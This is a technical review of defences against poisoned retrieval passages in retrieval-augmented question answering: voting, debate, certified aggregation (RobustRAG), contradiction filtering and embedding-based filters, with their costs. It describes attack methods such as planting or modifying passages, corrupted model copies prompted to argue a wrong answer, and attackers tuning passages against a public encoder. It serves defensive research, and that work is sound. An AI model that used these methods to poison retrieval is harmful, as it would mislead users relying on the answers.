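If most readers return the same false answer, changing how the answers are counted doesn't help. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves this for every rule that uses only the final answers and treats all readers alike and all answers alike. No such rule can pick the correct answer both more than half the time whenever a minority of readers is corrupted and at least half the time when a bare majority is corrupted.

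Suppose three of five readers answer 4,700 and two corrupted ones answer 5,000. A rule that resists a corrupted minority picks 4,700 more than half the time. Because the rule treats the two answers alike, it must also pick 5,000 more than half the time when three readers say 5,000 and two say 4,700. But three corrupted readers could produce that same split, and the rule would then pick the false answer more than half the time. Abstaining on every three-to-two split would avoid the false answer, but the rule would then fail to resist a corrupted minority.

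A system can avoid the result only by using more information. It can weight readers differently or check their answers against known facts. *The Consensus Trap* instead uses the reasoning behind the answers, which the models write together. They take turns adding at most 100 tokens (word fragments) to a shared response, and each model reads everything written so far before it continues. The system produces five such responses and takes a vote among their answers.

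The tests used five open models on six sets of problems in mathematics, logic and tracking objects. Each group had five copies of one model. The corrupted copies received a private line in their prompt stating that a particular wrong answer was definitely correct. Taking turns was more accurate than a plain vote by an average of 0.1 percentage points when the corrupted copies were a minority and 25.1 points when they were a majority. The largest gain was for Llama-3.3-70B on the object-tracking problems with three of five copies corrupted, where accuracy was 0.8% with a plain vote and 89.1% with taking turns.

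When only a minority of models is corrupted, taking turns can cause large losses that the average doesn't show. With two corrupted copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, it lowered accuracy on one set of algebra problems from 81.2% to 64.1%. Taking turns helps mostly when poison reaches many readers, so a designer who expects it to reach only a few has less reason to risk such losses.

To see why a minority of uncorrupted copies could prevail, the researchers stopped the shared responses after each turn and measured how strongly an uncorrupted copy of the model favoured the correct answer over the false one. On 32 algebra problems, a turn by an uncorrupted copy raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.35 on average, while a turn by a corrupted copy lowered them by only 0.05, so two uncorrupted turns outweighed three corrupted ones. The corrupted copies seem to have followed correct reasoning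 once it appeared in the response.

That advantage depends on reasoning that other models can check. A reader with the court's dimensions can write "94 × 50 = 4,700", and any later reader can confirm the multiplication. But if the question is when a telephone went on sale, and one reader's passage gives the true date while another's gives a false one, reasoning can't show which is right. Taking turns also loses the benefit of separate reading, because every reader sees the false claim.

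### Whether debate helps

In a debate, each model writes an answer, reads the others' answers and then revises its own. *The Consensus Trap* compared two rounds of debate followed by a vote with a plain vote in the same tests. Debate was 5.2 points less accurate than the plain vote when a minority of the copies was corrupted and 4.0 points more accurate when a majority was. It also required twice as much output.

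*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested how mixing different models affects debate. Panels of three models debated hard mathematics problems for five rounds. In the first revision, 89% of the honest models' answer changes ended in a wrong answer when the panel was three honest copies of Llama-3.1-70B. The figure fell to 35% when an honest gpt-oss-120b replaced one copy, but was 90% when gpt-oss-120b had instructions to argue for a wrong answer. By the last round, the honest models' accuracy was 42% in the all-Llama panel, 71% in the panel with the honest gpt-oss-120b and 22% in the panel with the adversarial one.

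Adding a different model can help a great deal, but because the members are open to correction, one bad member can also do serious damage. The improvement may also have come more from gpt-oss-120b being better at mathematics than from its being different, since the Llama panel needed the help. When the other two members were GPT-4.1, the share of harmful changes fell only from 74% to 59%.

The researchers then started with panels that already had an adversarial copy of the same model, and replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest gpt-oss-120b. This table shows how often at least one honest member ended up wrong on a question that all of them had first answered correctly:

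| Main model and questions | No adversary | Adversarial copy | Adversarial copy and honest gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science problems | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The different model helped in all three cases. Part of the improvement comes from how the rate is measured, though, because gpt-oss-120b is one of the two honest members in the last column. If it rarely abandons a correct answer, the rate falls even when the remaining Llama or GPT-4.1 is as easy to sway as before. The first column also shows that debate can lose correct answers without an adversary, as Llama panels did on about one question in seven.

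Both studies concern malicious readers, whose prompts push them toward a wrong answer whatever the evidence. A reader misled by a poisoned passage is honest but has bad evidence, and it could behave quite differently in a debate. Nilayam and colleagues told their adversary to commit to its answer and skip any checking. A misled reader has no such instructions and might change its answer when another reader shows it the court's dimensions, much as GPT-4 chose the right author for "What Child Is This?" when it had both passages. But a misled reader can also quote the poisoned document, which the attacker wrote to be believed, and this may persuade the other readers more than an unsupported claim would.

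Neither study measured which effect is stronger. Testing this would require giving readers separate passages, some of them poisoned, and having them vote before and after a debate. Without that evidence, it is safer to accept the first vote when it passes the threshold and to hold a debate only on questions that would otherwise go unanswered.

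## Guaranteeing the answer against a fixed number of poisoned passages

Every attack success rate so far comes from particular planted passages, and a better attacker might have written more effective ones. A certificate removes this uncertainty by proving, for one question and its k retrieved passages, that no attack corrupting up to m of those passages can change the system's correct answer, whatever text the attacker puts in them. (Here m counts passages, not groups.) The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the models and the question in advance. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions that have such a proof.

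Voting makes these proofs possible because it reduces the attacker's endless choice of texts to a few possible effects. A reader with a poisoned passage may return any answer, but it still casts only one vote, so it is enough to check the worst combination of votes. When a single reader takes all the passages together, one poisoned passage can produce any answer, and there are no separate votes to limit its effect.

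### Working out the limit for a vote

Suppose ten readers each get one clean passage about basketball courts. Six answer 4,700 square feet, one answers 5,000 by an honest mistake, and three find no answer. An attacker who wants 5,000 then corrupts m of the passages. In the worst case, every corrupted passage was one that had led its reader to 4,700, and that reader now answers 5,000. The true answer is left with 6 − m votes and the false one has 1 + m, so the true answer wins if

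$$6 - m > 1 + m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m < 2.5.$$

The vote is certified to withstand two corrupted passages, since the original answer still wins by four votes to three in the worst case. With three corrupted passages, the attacker can win by four to three.

If the attacker can only add passages and all ten clean ones stay in the set, the true answer keeps its six votes. It wins as long as 6 > 1 + m, so the vote tolerates four poisoned passages. In general, if the correct answer leads its closest rival by d votes, the certificate requires d > 2m when poison replaces clean passages and d > m when it is only added.

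Most retrievers return a fixed number of passages, so a planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one. Xiang and colleagues, who developed RobustRAG, call this injection, and they call the rewriting of any retrieved passage modification. The limit under injection depends on what the lowest-ranked readers would have answered:

| How the poison enters | Worst vote at the limit | Poisoned passages tolerated |
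|---|---|---|
| Replaces any of the ten | 4 to 3 | 2 |
| Pushes out the lowest-ranked, three of which gave no answer | 6 to 4 | 3 |
| Joins the ten and pushes out none | 6 to 5 | 4 |

(The middle row assumes that the fourth passage from the bottom led to 4,700, so a fourth planted passage would produce a tie.)

An answer can't be certified if few readers find it. If only two of five do, replacing one useful passage produces a tie, with one vote for the correct answer and one for the attacker's. Most of the Natural Questions items that Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked have this problem.

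Giving each reader two passages usually lowers the limit. Suppose a reader answers 4,700 whenever at least one of its passages supports that answer. If the six useful passages reach all five readers, the clean vote is 5 to 0 and the limit under replacement is still two. If they reach four readers, the limit is one. If they reach only three, the vote is 3 to 1 and one replacement can force a tie. Under random pairing, the useful passages reach five readers 38% of the time, four readers 57% of the time and three readers 5% of the time. If passages are instead paired by neighbouring rank, an injected passage also shifts the pairs below it, so the proof has to hold for every position where the passage could land.

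These calculations start from clean votes and a known correct answer, which are available only in testing. In a live system, some votes may already come from poisoned passages, but the system can apply the replacement rule in reverse. If the vote is six to one and we assume at most two passages are poisoned, the clean vote was at worst four to three for the same answer, so the attack hasn't changed the winner. The winner could still be false, because the unpoisoned passages could be wrong.

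### Certifying free-text answers with keywords

RobustRAG, the first defence with certificates for free-text answers, uses a plain vote only for multiple-choice questions, where the answers are easy to match. For free text, it splits the passages among separate readers, one each by default, with a prompt to reply "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. It then combines the replies by counting keywords or adding up next-word probabilities.

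In keyword aggregation, software extracts the informative words from each answer (mainly nouns, names, numbers and adjectives), along with phrases made of such words. Each keyword counts once per answer, so a poisoned reader that repeats "5,000" ten times adds only one to its count. The system keeps the keywords whose count is at least

$$\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta),$$

where n is the number of readers that answered, and α and β are settings (0.2 and 3 for short answers). It sorts the surviving keywords alphabetically and gives them to the model with the question but no passages, and the model writes the final answer.

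In the clean basketball vote, seven readers answered, so the threshold is 1.4. "4,700" survives with a count of six, and "5,000" is removed with a count of one. If one planted passage replaces a passage that had given no answer, eight readers answer, the threshold rises to 1.6, and "5,000" has a count of two. Both numbers then survive, and the final prompt lists them without their counts. Because the prompt omits 4,700's lead of six to two, the model has to choose using its own knowledge. A plain vote would have tolerated this attack and a second poisoned passage. Raising α to 0.3 would raise the threshold to 2.4 and remove "5,000". Xiang and colleagues found that higher thresholds raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy somewhat, because they also remove correct keywords.

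To certify a question against m injected passages, the procedure drops the m lowest-ranked passages and counts the keywords in the answers from the remaining clean passages. A keyword that already reaches the threshold always stays on the list, because an injected passage can't lower its count, and one that would fall short even with m more votes is always left out. The attacker controls whether the other keywords are included, so the procedure runs the final prompt with every possible combination of them and certifies the question only if every resulting answer is correct. For the basketball question with m = 1, the model must answer 4,700 both with and without "5,000" on the list. If the attacker controls more than 15 keywords, there are more than 32,000 combinations, and the procedure counts the question as uncertified without testing them.

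The published pseudocode checks only words from the clean answers, so it could wrongly certify a question when the attacker can introduce a new word. A word that appears in no clean answer survives if the poisoned answers alone reach the threshold, and a sound implementation has to refuse certification whenever this can happen. With α at 0.2 and one poisoned passage, the attacker can introduce such a word whenever five or fewer readers answer. With two poisoned passages among ten, the attacker can always do so at this setting, because the threshold never exceeds two. Certifying against more poisoned passages therefore requires higher thresholds.

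### Certifying one word at a time

RobustRAG's other method combines the readers' predictions while they generate the answer. At each step, every reader assigns a probability to each possible next token. The system leaves out readers that are very likely to output "I don't know" and adds up the remaining probabilities for each token. It adds the token with the largest total to a shared answer, which every reader then continues.

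Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so m added poisoned readers can change the gap between two tokens' summed probabilities by at most m. Suppose six clean readers each give "4" a probability of 0.9 as the first token, and the mistaken one gives "5" a probability of 0.9. If the remaining probability is spread over other tokens, the gap is 5.4 − 0.9 = 4.5, so "4" stays ahead even with four added poisoned readers. A short answer is certified only if the gap between the two leading tokens exceeds m at every step.

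Few long answers would meet this condition at every token, so RobustRAG sets a minimum gap, η, for them. When the actual gap is η or less, the system uses the token that the model would have written without any passages. An attacker may be able to trigger this fallback but can't choose the token it produces. The certification procedure follows both continuations wherever the attacker could decide whether the fallback is used, then scores every finished answer and reports the lowest score.

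### Clean, attacked and certified accuracy

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on the 100 RealtimeQA questions and 100 from Natural Questions, with ten Google Search passages per question. The attack followed PoisonedRAG but injected a single passage that repeated the false text ten times. The certified column applies to every possible injected passage.

| Model and method | Questions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under this attack | Certified accuracy (m = 1) |
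|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, keywords | RealtimeQA | 71% | 72% | 38% |
| Mistral-7B, next token | RealtimeQA | 62% | 56% | 37% |
| Llama-2-7B, keywords | RealtimeQA | 64% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama-2-7B, next token | RealtimeQA | 61% | 60% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | RealtimeQA | 56.4% | 51.6% | 37.8% |
| Mistral-7B, keywords | Natural Questions | 61% | 64% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B, next token | Natural Questions | 62% | 63% | 29% |
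| Llama-2-7B, keywords | Natural Questions | 56% | 55% | 31% |
| Llama-2-7B, next token | Natural Questions | 53% | 51% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5, keywords | Natural Questions | 54.2% | 52.6% | 37.0% |

With the defence, the attack lowered accuracy by at most six points. Without it, the attack cut Mistral-7B's accuracy on RealtimeQA to 16% and made the model give the attacker's answer on 80% of the questions. Keyword aggregation reduced that share to 15%.

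Certified accuracy is much lower than accuracy under attack. Mistral-7B with keyword counting answered 72 RealtimeQA questions correctly under attack, but only 38 of those answers were certified. A better attack might change the other 34, or they might be safe in a way the procedure can't prove. The attack wasn't designed to exploit keyword counting, so its failure on those questions is only weak evidence that the answers are safe.

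Accuracy falls much less when the answers are easy to match. In a multiple-choice version of RealtimeQA, which uses the plain vote, Mistral-7B had 81% clean and 71% certified accuracy. With three injected passages among ten, its certified accuracy was still above 50%. Seeing the options also makes the task easier for the readers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combining step. It still suggests that, for questions with short standard answers, grouping equivalent answers and counting votes may certify more answers than keywords do. But the grouping would also have to be immune to manipulation, so it couldn't be done by a language model that reads the poisoned answers.

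The difference between injection and modification is as large in practice as in the worked example. Xiang and colleagues certified Mistral-7B against both kinds of attack, with one passage affected:

| Method | Questions | Injected passage | Modified passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 71% | 59% |
| Keywords | RealtimeQA | 38% | 28% |
| Next token | RealtimeQA | 37% | 23% |
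| Keywords | Natural Questions | 26% | 20% |
| Next token | Natural Questions | 29% | 13% |

Modification requires the ability to edit a retrieved article, so an attacker who can only add new web pages is limited to injection. The right-hand column applies to collections that anyone can edit.

The models also wrote short biographies of 50 people, which another language model scored from 0 to 100. Mistral-7B scored 78.4 without a defence. With next-token aggregation and η set to 4, it scored 63.4, and its average certified score was 51.2. Setting η to 1 raised the clean score to 71.2, with a reported certified score of 45.6. The 45.6 is only an estimate because, when a question had more than about a thousand possible answers, the researchers sometimes scored a random hundred and took the lowest, which can miss the true minimum.

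The certificates also assume that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Xiang and colleagues therefore had the models choose the most probable token at every step. The GPT-3.5 results include fractions of a percentage point even though there were only 100 questions, so they are probably averages over repeated runs whose outputs differed. If so, they are not strict guarantees.

### Later systems with different guarantees

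Three later systems also have theorems, but none proves that the final answer is correct. Shen and colleagues prove that ReliabilityRAG will probably select only honest passages. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how far poison can move an embedding, the vector that represents a text. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter removes all the poison if the embeddings meet certain conditions.

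| System | What the theorem guarantees | Limit on poison | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A correct answer, or a minimum score | m, checked for each question | Same input always gives same output |
| ReliabilityRAG | Probably no poisoned passage selected | One fifth of the passages | Few errors in detecting contradictions |
| PRA-RAG | A maximum shift in an embedding | Over half of all combinations clean | Clean and poisoned combinations lie apart |
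| RAGSentinel | No poisoned passage selected | Under half of the passages | Honest passages close together, poison far away |

All three systems first read or embed the passages separately, then use them as a group to select the evidence. A single reader, rather than a group of readers, chooses the answer from that evidence.

### The largest set without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG first has the reading model answer from each passage alone and drops passages that yield "I don't know". An entailment model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system looks for the largest set of passages in which no two answers contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. The reading model then answers from the full text of the selected passages.

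If six basketball passages support 4,700 and three support 5,000, the method chooses 4,700, as a vote would. Unlike a vote, it can also keep passages that add different but compatible facts, which helps with long answers.

If the entailment model made no mistakes and honest answers never contradicted one another, the system would select exactly the honest passages whenever they were in the majority. The main theorem allows some mistakes but requires that at most a fifth of the passages be poisoned. Under these conditions, the chance of selecting any poisoned passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

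The conditions on the entailment model are harder to meet than this suggests. With h honest passages, the theorem requires the model to find a false contradiction in fewer than 1/(2h) of honest pairs. That limit is 6.25% for ten passages with two poisoned, and 1.25% for fifty with ten poisoned. The theorem's probability improves with more passages, but the allowed error rate falls, so a model with a fixed error rate eventually fails the condition. Shen and colleagues chose a model with about 91% accuracy on a standard test and 70% on one designed to be difficult. Those scores include other kinds of errors, so they don't show whether the model meets the condition. Honest sources can also disagree. A passage about the international court gives 4,520 square feet, and the entailment model might reasonably classify that as contradicting 4,700.

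The theorem also assumes that poisoned passages can be detected when read alone. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants a different final answer must plant passages that contradict the honest ones. This is reasonable for passages that state a false fact outright. But the final reader gets the selected passages together, and a passage that supports the common answer when read alone can still mislead when read with others. The scattered hints that Pereira and colleagues studied worked only in combination. A vote that never pools the passages doesn't have this weakness.

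The main experiments used prompt injection, and Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted falsehoods. With GPT-4o-mini, ten passages and one attacked, the results were as follows (biographies again have a score out of 100):

| Task | Attack | One reader, no defence | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Natural Questions | Top passage | 31.2% | 59.6% |
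| Natural Questions | Tenth passage | 41.0% | 65.4% |
| Biographies | None | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Biographies | Top passage | 65.6 | 77.9 |
| Biographies | Tenth passage | 9.8 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost about a point or less without an attack, and the biographies show the advantage of giving the final reader whole passages.

Checking every subset becomes impractical beyond about twenty passages, so Shen and colleagues also tested a version that samples subsets. It draws twenty random pairs from fifty ranked passages, with each passage 10% less likely to be drawn than the one above it. The model answers from each pair, and the method looks for the largest set of consistent answers. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, accuracy was 72% without an attack, 54% when the attacker's passage ranked first, 68% when it ranked 25th and 72% when it ranked 50th.

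The weights explain most of this pattern. The top passage appears in about four of the twenty pairs on average. The passage at rank 50 has only about a 2% chance of appearing in any of them, so an attack there almost never reaches the model. The same caution applies to a test in which the method still performed reasonably well with 40% of the passages corrupted, because the attacker controlled the lowest-ranked passages. Under these weights, the bottom twenty of fifty account for less than 4% of the draws. The weighting protects well if poisoned passages rank low, but PoisonedRAG designs its passages to rank near the top.

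### Guarantees about embeddings

PRA-RAG compares combinations of passages before any model answers. With its default settings, it retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 combinations of three. It represents each combination by joining its passages' embeddings, then measures the angle between each pair of combinations. It selects the combination that needs the smallest angle to include more than half of the others. The system averages the three embeddings in that combination, giving more weight to passages closer to the question, and passes the result to the language model instead of text. For closed models such as GPT-3.5, another model first turns the average back into text.

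The method requires more than half of the combinations to be free of poison. With e poisoned passages among k, and combinations of size n, the condition is

$$\binom{k-e}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{k}{n}.$$

One poisoned passage among eight leaves 35 of the 56 combinations clean, which is enough, but two leave only 20. So with eight passages, PRA-RAG can tolerate only one poisoned passage, even though six clean passages would still outnumber two poisoned ones three to one. Larger combinations lower this limit. With twelve passages, combinations of three tolerate two poisoned passages, but combinations of four or five tolerate only one.

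The theorem limits the angle between the combinations chosen with and without poison. Tan and colleagues report average limits under attack of 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. Two unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are typically about 90 degrees apart, so the higher limits exclude very little. Hoche and colleagues found that changing the key fact in a sentence may barely move its embedding, so even a small angle wouldn't guarantee a true answer.

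Tan and colleagues say their guarantee relies only on a clean majority, not on how the embeddings are distributed. In their appendix, however, they assume a gap between clean combinations and those with poison, and say that without one no method of this type can guarantee a clean selection. A clean majority is therefore not enough to show that the system picks clean passages. An attacker who copied a true passage and changed only a number would make the gap small.

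The measured results are better than the theorem suggests. With one poisoned passage among eight, attack success rates were 9% or lower across six models, three question sets and four attacks. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, PRA-RAG reduced the rate from 46% to 1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 61% to 60%. For Vicuna-7B on the same questions, the attack success rate fell from 45% to 1%, but clean accuracy fell from 67% to 53%.

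RAGSentinel also looks for passages that differ from the rest, using a separate text encoder. For each passage, it measures how much the encoder's internal state changes when the passage accompanies the question. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds a central point that a minority of outliers can't move far. Passages far from this point and from their nearest neighbours get a high score. The system keeps the lowest-scoring passages, at most half of the total, and one model answers from them.

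The theorem guarantees that the kept passages are all honest if the honest ones form a tight group and the poison lies far enough away, but the required distance is very large. Suppose one of ten passages is poisoned. After the subtraction, the ten vectors sum to zero, so the average of the nine honest ones is a ninth as long as the poisoned vector. The theorem requires this average to be longer than 1.25 times the greatest distance between any two honest vectors, so the poisoned vector must be more than 11 times as long as that distance. Ten web pages on one question would rarely be so uniform, so RAGSentinel's low attack success rates are better treated as experimental results than as consequences of the proof.

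RAGSentinel did well in experiments. Quan and colleagues tested three open models on three question sets, with one PoisonedRAG passage among ten. The attack succeeded on 32% to 61% of questions without a defence and 3% to 11% with RAGSentinel. Discarding half the passages lowered accuracy in some cases, with Llama-3.1-8B's clean accuracy on HotpotQA falling from 76% to 61%. Attackers who knew the method raised the success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to 11% at most, but they had no access to the encoder. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is public, so an attacker who guessed that the system used it could test passages against it. Quan and colleagues list defending against such an attacker as an open problem.

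### When there is more poison than the proof allows

A certificate for two poisoned passages guarantees nothing if there are three. The answer may be unaffected, but the system can't warn the user if it changes, because it can't tell how many passages are poisoned.

The guarantees in these studies cover few poisoned passages compared with the original attack. Most of the RobustRAG results allow one poisoned passage among ten, whereas a PoisonedRAG attacker plants five per question. If all five reach a set of ten, RobustRAG's certified accuracy is zero, because clean passages can no longer outnumber poisoned ones. Certifying a vote against five replaced passages would take at least eleven correct votes before the attack, even if no reader made a mistake on a clean passage. Few questions have that many useful passages, so a system facing this attacker has to remove poisoned passages before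 the vote. Xiang and colleagues recommend extending the defence to retrieval for this reason. Grouping passages by source would also help if the attacker controls only a few sources.

Against known attacks, performance can decline more gradually than the proofs suggest. PRA-RAG's attack success rate stayed at or below 3% with four poisoned passages among twenty, even though at most 49% of the combinations were clean. RAGSentinel kept the rate below 14% with two poisoned passages among ten. With four of the ten poisoned, still a minority, it gave more false answers than correct ones. None of these tests shows what an attacker could achieve by designing passages for the conditions where the proof no longer applies.

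A voting system can make failure above the limit less likely by abstaining when the lead is too small. To be sure that two replacements haven't changed the winner, it needs a lead of at least five votes. The clean basketball vote, six to one, just qualifies. If an attacker replaces three or four useful passages, the system then abstains instead of giving a false answer, and the attacker must replace five to make it return 5,000. But replacing even one useful passage cuts the lead to three, so the system abstains.

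## Counting the cost

Each reader is a separate call to a language model, so an ensemble that can outvote two poisoned passages needs at least five calls where an ordinary system needs one. Providers charge by the token, usually at a higher rate for output (the answer and any reasoning before it) than for input (the question, instructions and passages), so the bill doesn't depend only on the number of calls. The user's wait depends mainly on how many calls run at the same time.

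### A worked example

Suppose the retriever returns ten passages of 150 tokens each, and the question and instructions take another 200 tokens. A single reader gets 10 × 150 + 200 = 1,700 input tokens. If ten readers get one passage each, every reader also needs the question and instructions, so the total is 10 × (150 + 200) = 3,500 tokens, about twice as many. Three models that each read all ten passages use 3 × 1,700 = 5,100 tokens.

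The price comparison assumes that every call produces 500 output tokens and that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, so the output of one call costs as much as 2,500 input tokens. These numbers are illustrative, and they treat all the models as equally expensive. The last column shows the same comparison for readers that give only a 20-token answer.

| Arrangement | Calls | Input tokens | Cost, 500 output tokens per call | Cost, 20 output tokens per call |
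|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, all ten passages | 1 | 1,700 | 1 | 1 |
| Three models, all ten passages each | 3 | 5,100 | 3 | 3 |
| Five readers, two passages each | 5 | 2,500 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Ten readers, one passage each | 10 | 3,500 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Three models on each single passage | 30 | 10,500 | 20.4 | 7.5 |

With 500 output tokens per call, output makes up 88% of the cost of the ten one-passage readers. Dividing the passages keeps the input small, but every reader still writes its own answer. As outputs get longer, the relative cost approaches the number of calls, which fits Pan and colleagues' remark that cost grows linearly with the number of readers. A model that reasons at length might write 5,000 tokens before answering, and ten such readers would cost 9.5 times as much as one.

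Copying a fact out of a 150-token passage rarely takes long reasoning, so the simplest way to reduce compute is to limit the readers' output. Dividing the passages may also take less compute than the example suggests, because a reader with one passage has less to reconcile than a reader with ten and will probably write less.

Five readers with two passages each cost only slightly more than three models sharing all ten, and only the first arrangement limits the attacker's votes. Having three models read every passage costs three times as much as using one but doesn't reduce the attacker's share of the votes, because each planted passage reaches three of thirty readers instead of one of ten. The extra money only protects against one model's own mistakes.

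Running the calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't change the total cost, and the system still has to wait for the slowest call. If one call in twenty is unusually slow, a batch of ten will include at least one slow call 40% of the time, and a batch of thirty will 79% of the time.

### Measured running times

Xiang and colleagues timed RobustRAG with Mistral-7B on a single A100, a data-centre GPU, giving each of ten readers one passage. These are the average seconds per question:

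| Task | One reader | Keywords | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers, one worked example in the prompt | 0.44 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Short answers, four worked examples | 0.46 | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| Biographies | 7.69 | 14.90 | 9.62 |

On multiple-choice questions, the plain vote took 0.62 seconds and a single reader 0.38. Across all the tasks, the defence was 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than one reader. Despite making ten calls, it was less than ten times slower because each call processes one passage instead of ten. The keyword method also needs an eleventh call to write the final answer, which can't start until the other ten have finished.

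Going from one worked example to four hardly slowed the single reader, but it more than doubled the running time of the next-token method, because each of that method's readers has to process the examples separately.

Shen and colleagues' ReliabilityRAG also needs up to eleven calls for ten passages, one for each passage and one for the final answer. Before the final call, a much smaller entailment model checks up to 45 pairs of answers for contradictions, and a search through the 1,024 possible subsets of passages takes milliseconds. The final call reads the selected passages again, so the input in the worked example could reach 5,200 tokens, and the total cost would be about 7.8 times that of one reader.

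PRA-RAG compares embeddings, so checking 56 combinations of passages takes no extra calls to the answering model. Tan and colleagues found that it took about 6 seconds per question, averaged over 100 questions, compared with 26 to 27 seconds for RobustRAG with keywords.

That figure for RobustRAG is very different from the one its developers published. Two further papers, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) and *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), timed RobustRAG while testing their own filters.

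| Measured by | Set-up | RobustRAG, seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, keywords, short answers | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Kim, Lee and Koo | Six models, from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Llama-2-13B | 2.3 to 23.4 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two RTX 4090 GPUs | 12.0 |
| Tan and colleagues | Keywords, three question sets | 25.9 to 27.0 |

The slowest measurement is more than twenty times the fastest. Hardware and model size account for some of the difference, and running the calls one after another instead of in parallel could account for much of the rest. A designer can therefore learn little from the running times reported in any one paper and should time the ensemble on the system that will run it.

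### Smaller readers, early stopping and caching

The worked example assumed that every reader uses the same model as the ordinary system. Ten one-passage readers cost no more than one large reader if their model costs about a seventh as much per token. Cui and Liu found that small models repeat injected false claims more often than the best large ones. This matters less when the passages are divided among readers, because the design already assumes that every reader with a poisoned passage is compromised.

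The greater risk with small readers is that they miss the answer in unpoisoned passages. Suppose four unpoisoned passages contain the answer, two planted ones always mislead their readers, and the other readers abstain. The correct answer wins outright if at least three of the four readers whose passages contain it find it. If each finds it 95% of the time, the correct answer wins 98.6% of the time, but if a smaller model finds it only 80% of the time, that falls to 81.9%.

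Calling the readers in turn and stopping once the remaining votes can't change the winner also saves calls. In the best case for the basketball question, with eight votes for 4,700 and two for 5,000, the system can stop at the sixth vote for 4,700. If the readers are called in random order, that takes 7.3 calls on average, a saving of about a quarter. When all ten readers agree, it takes six. In the less favourable case, where only four readers answer 4,700, stopping early saves less than one call on average, so most of the savings come on easy questions.

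The rule never changes the winner, but it discards information about the size of the lead. A system that needs a five-vote lead to rule out the effect of two replaced passages must continue until that lead is certain. With ten readers, it needs eight votes for the same answer, which takes 9.8 calls on average when the full vote would be 8–2. A looser rule, such as stopping at the first three matching answers, would take fewer calls but would let an attacker choose the answer if the attacker's three passages ranked first.

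Early stopping also makes the user wait longer, because the calls no longer all run at once. One compromise is to call six readers together and the other four only if those six don't all agree, since six matching votes already decide the result. With two poisoned passages among ten, six randomly chosen readers will all have unpoisoned passages only 13% of the time, so an attacked question will usually need both rounds.

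Prompt caching reduces the cost of repeated input. The server stores its processed version of the start of a prompt and reuses it when another prompt to the same model starts with the same text. The instructions and question must therefore come before the passage. In the example, caching could save the repeated 200 tokens for nine of the ten readers, or 1,800 of the 3,500 input tokens. Even if cached tokens were free, this would cut the total cost by 6% when each reader writes 500 tokens and by 40% when each writes 20.

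Caching helps more when the prompt contains long worked examples. Xiang and colleagues therefore suggest reusing the shared beginning of the prompts, or training the model so that it no longer needs the examples. Different models can't share a cache, so caching saves less computation in a mixed committee.

### Calling the ensemble only on suspicion

Most questions aren't under attack, so a system could answer them with one reader and use the ensemble only when something looks wrong, though it is hard to recognise which questions need it. If the system called ten one-passage readers on a tenth of the questions, it would use on average 1 + 0.1 × 6.8, or about 1.7, times as much computation as one reader.

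An obvious approach is to have two or three readers answer from the same passages and call extra readers only if the answers differ. The three-vendor panel worked roughly this way, with a second vote after a disagreement, for at most six calls. Its models agreed slightly more when all five passages were poisoned than when none were, so a system using this trigger would probably have called extra readers less often when the evidence was entirely false.

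Missing those questions matters little, because no vote could have found the truth in five false passages. The more serious misses are questions with a few planted passages among many clean ones, where separate readers could have outvoted the poison. A planted passage that misleads one reader of the whole pool may well mislead all of them. The readers in the low-compute first stage then agree on a false answer, and the system never calls the readers that would have corrected it.

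The system can check the answer against what a model says from memory, which doesn't depend on the retrieved passages. In the example, this check adds a call with 200 input tokens, which brings the cost to 1.6 times that of one reader before the ensemble runs. It will also raise false alarms about recent events and miss attacks on facts the model never learned. Alternatively, the system can always use the ensemble for certain kinds of questions, such as those about drug doses, so that an attacker can't avoid it by writing better passages.

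If the passages determine when the system calls the full ensemble, an attacker can try to write passages that avoid triggering it. They could also run up the operator's bill by planting passages that cause disagreement, which would make the system call the full ensemble repeatedly.

### Filters that need no extra model calls

GuardRAG and RAGDefender remove suspicious passages before a single reader answers. Both rely on the fact that passages written to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another. Kim, Lee and Koo, who developed RAGDefender, measured an average similarity on MS-MARCO of 0.976 between the planted passages and 0.309 between the others.

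GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of the usual five and drops near-duplicates. It then measures each passage's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and finds the largest gap between consecutive values. The midpoint of that gap determines how close passages must be to form a group. Each group of at least three passages gets a score that rises with its size, its compactness and its closeness to the question. GuardRAG discards the highest-scoring group and gives the remaining passages to the reading model.

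Jiao and colleagues compared the costs of several defences, including InstructRAG, in which one model learns to explain which passages are useful before it answers:

| Defence | Seconds per question | Language-model tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | 12.0 | 1,476 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 11.3 | 1,979 |
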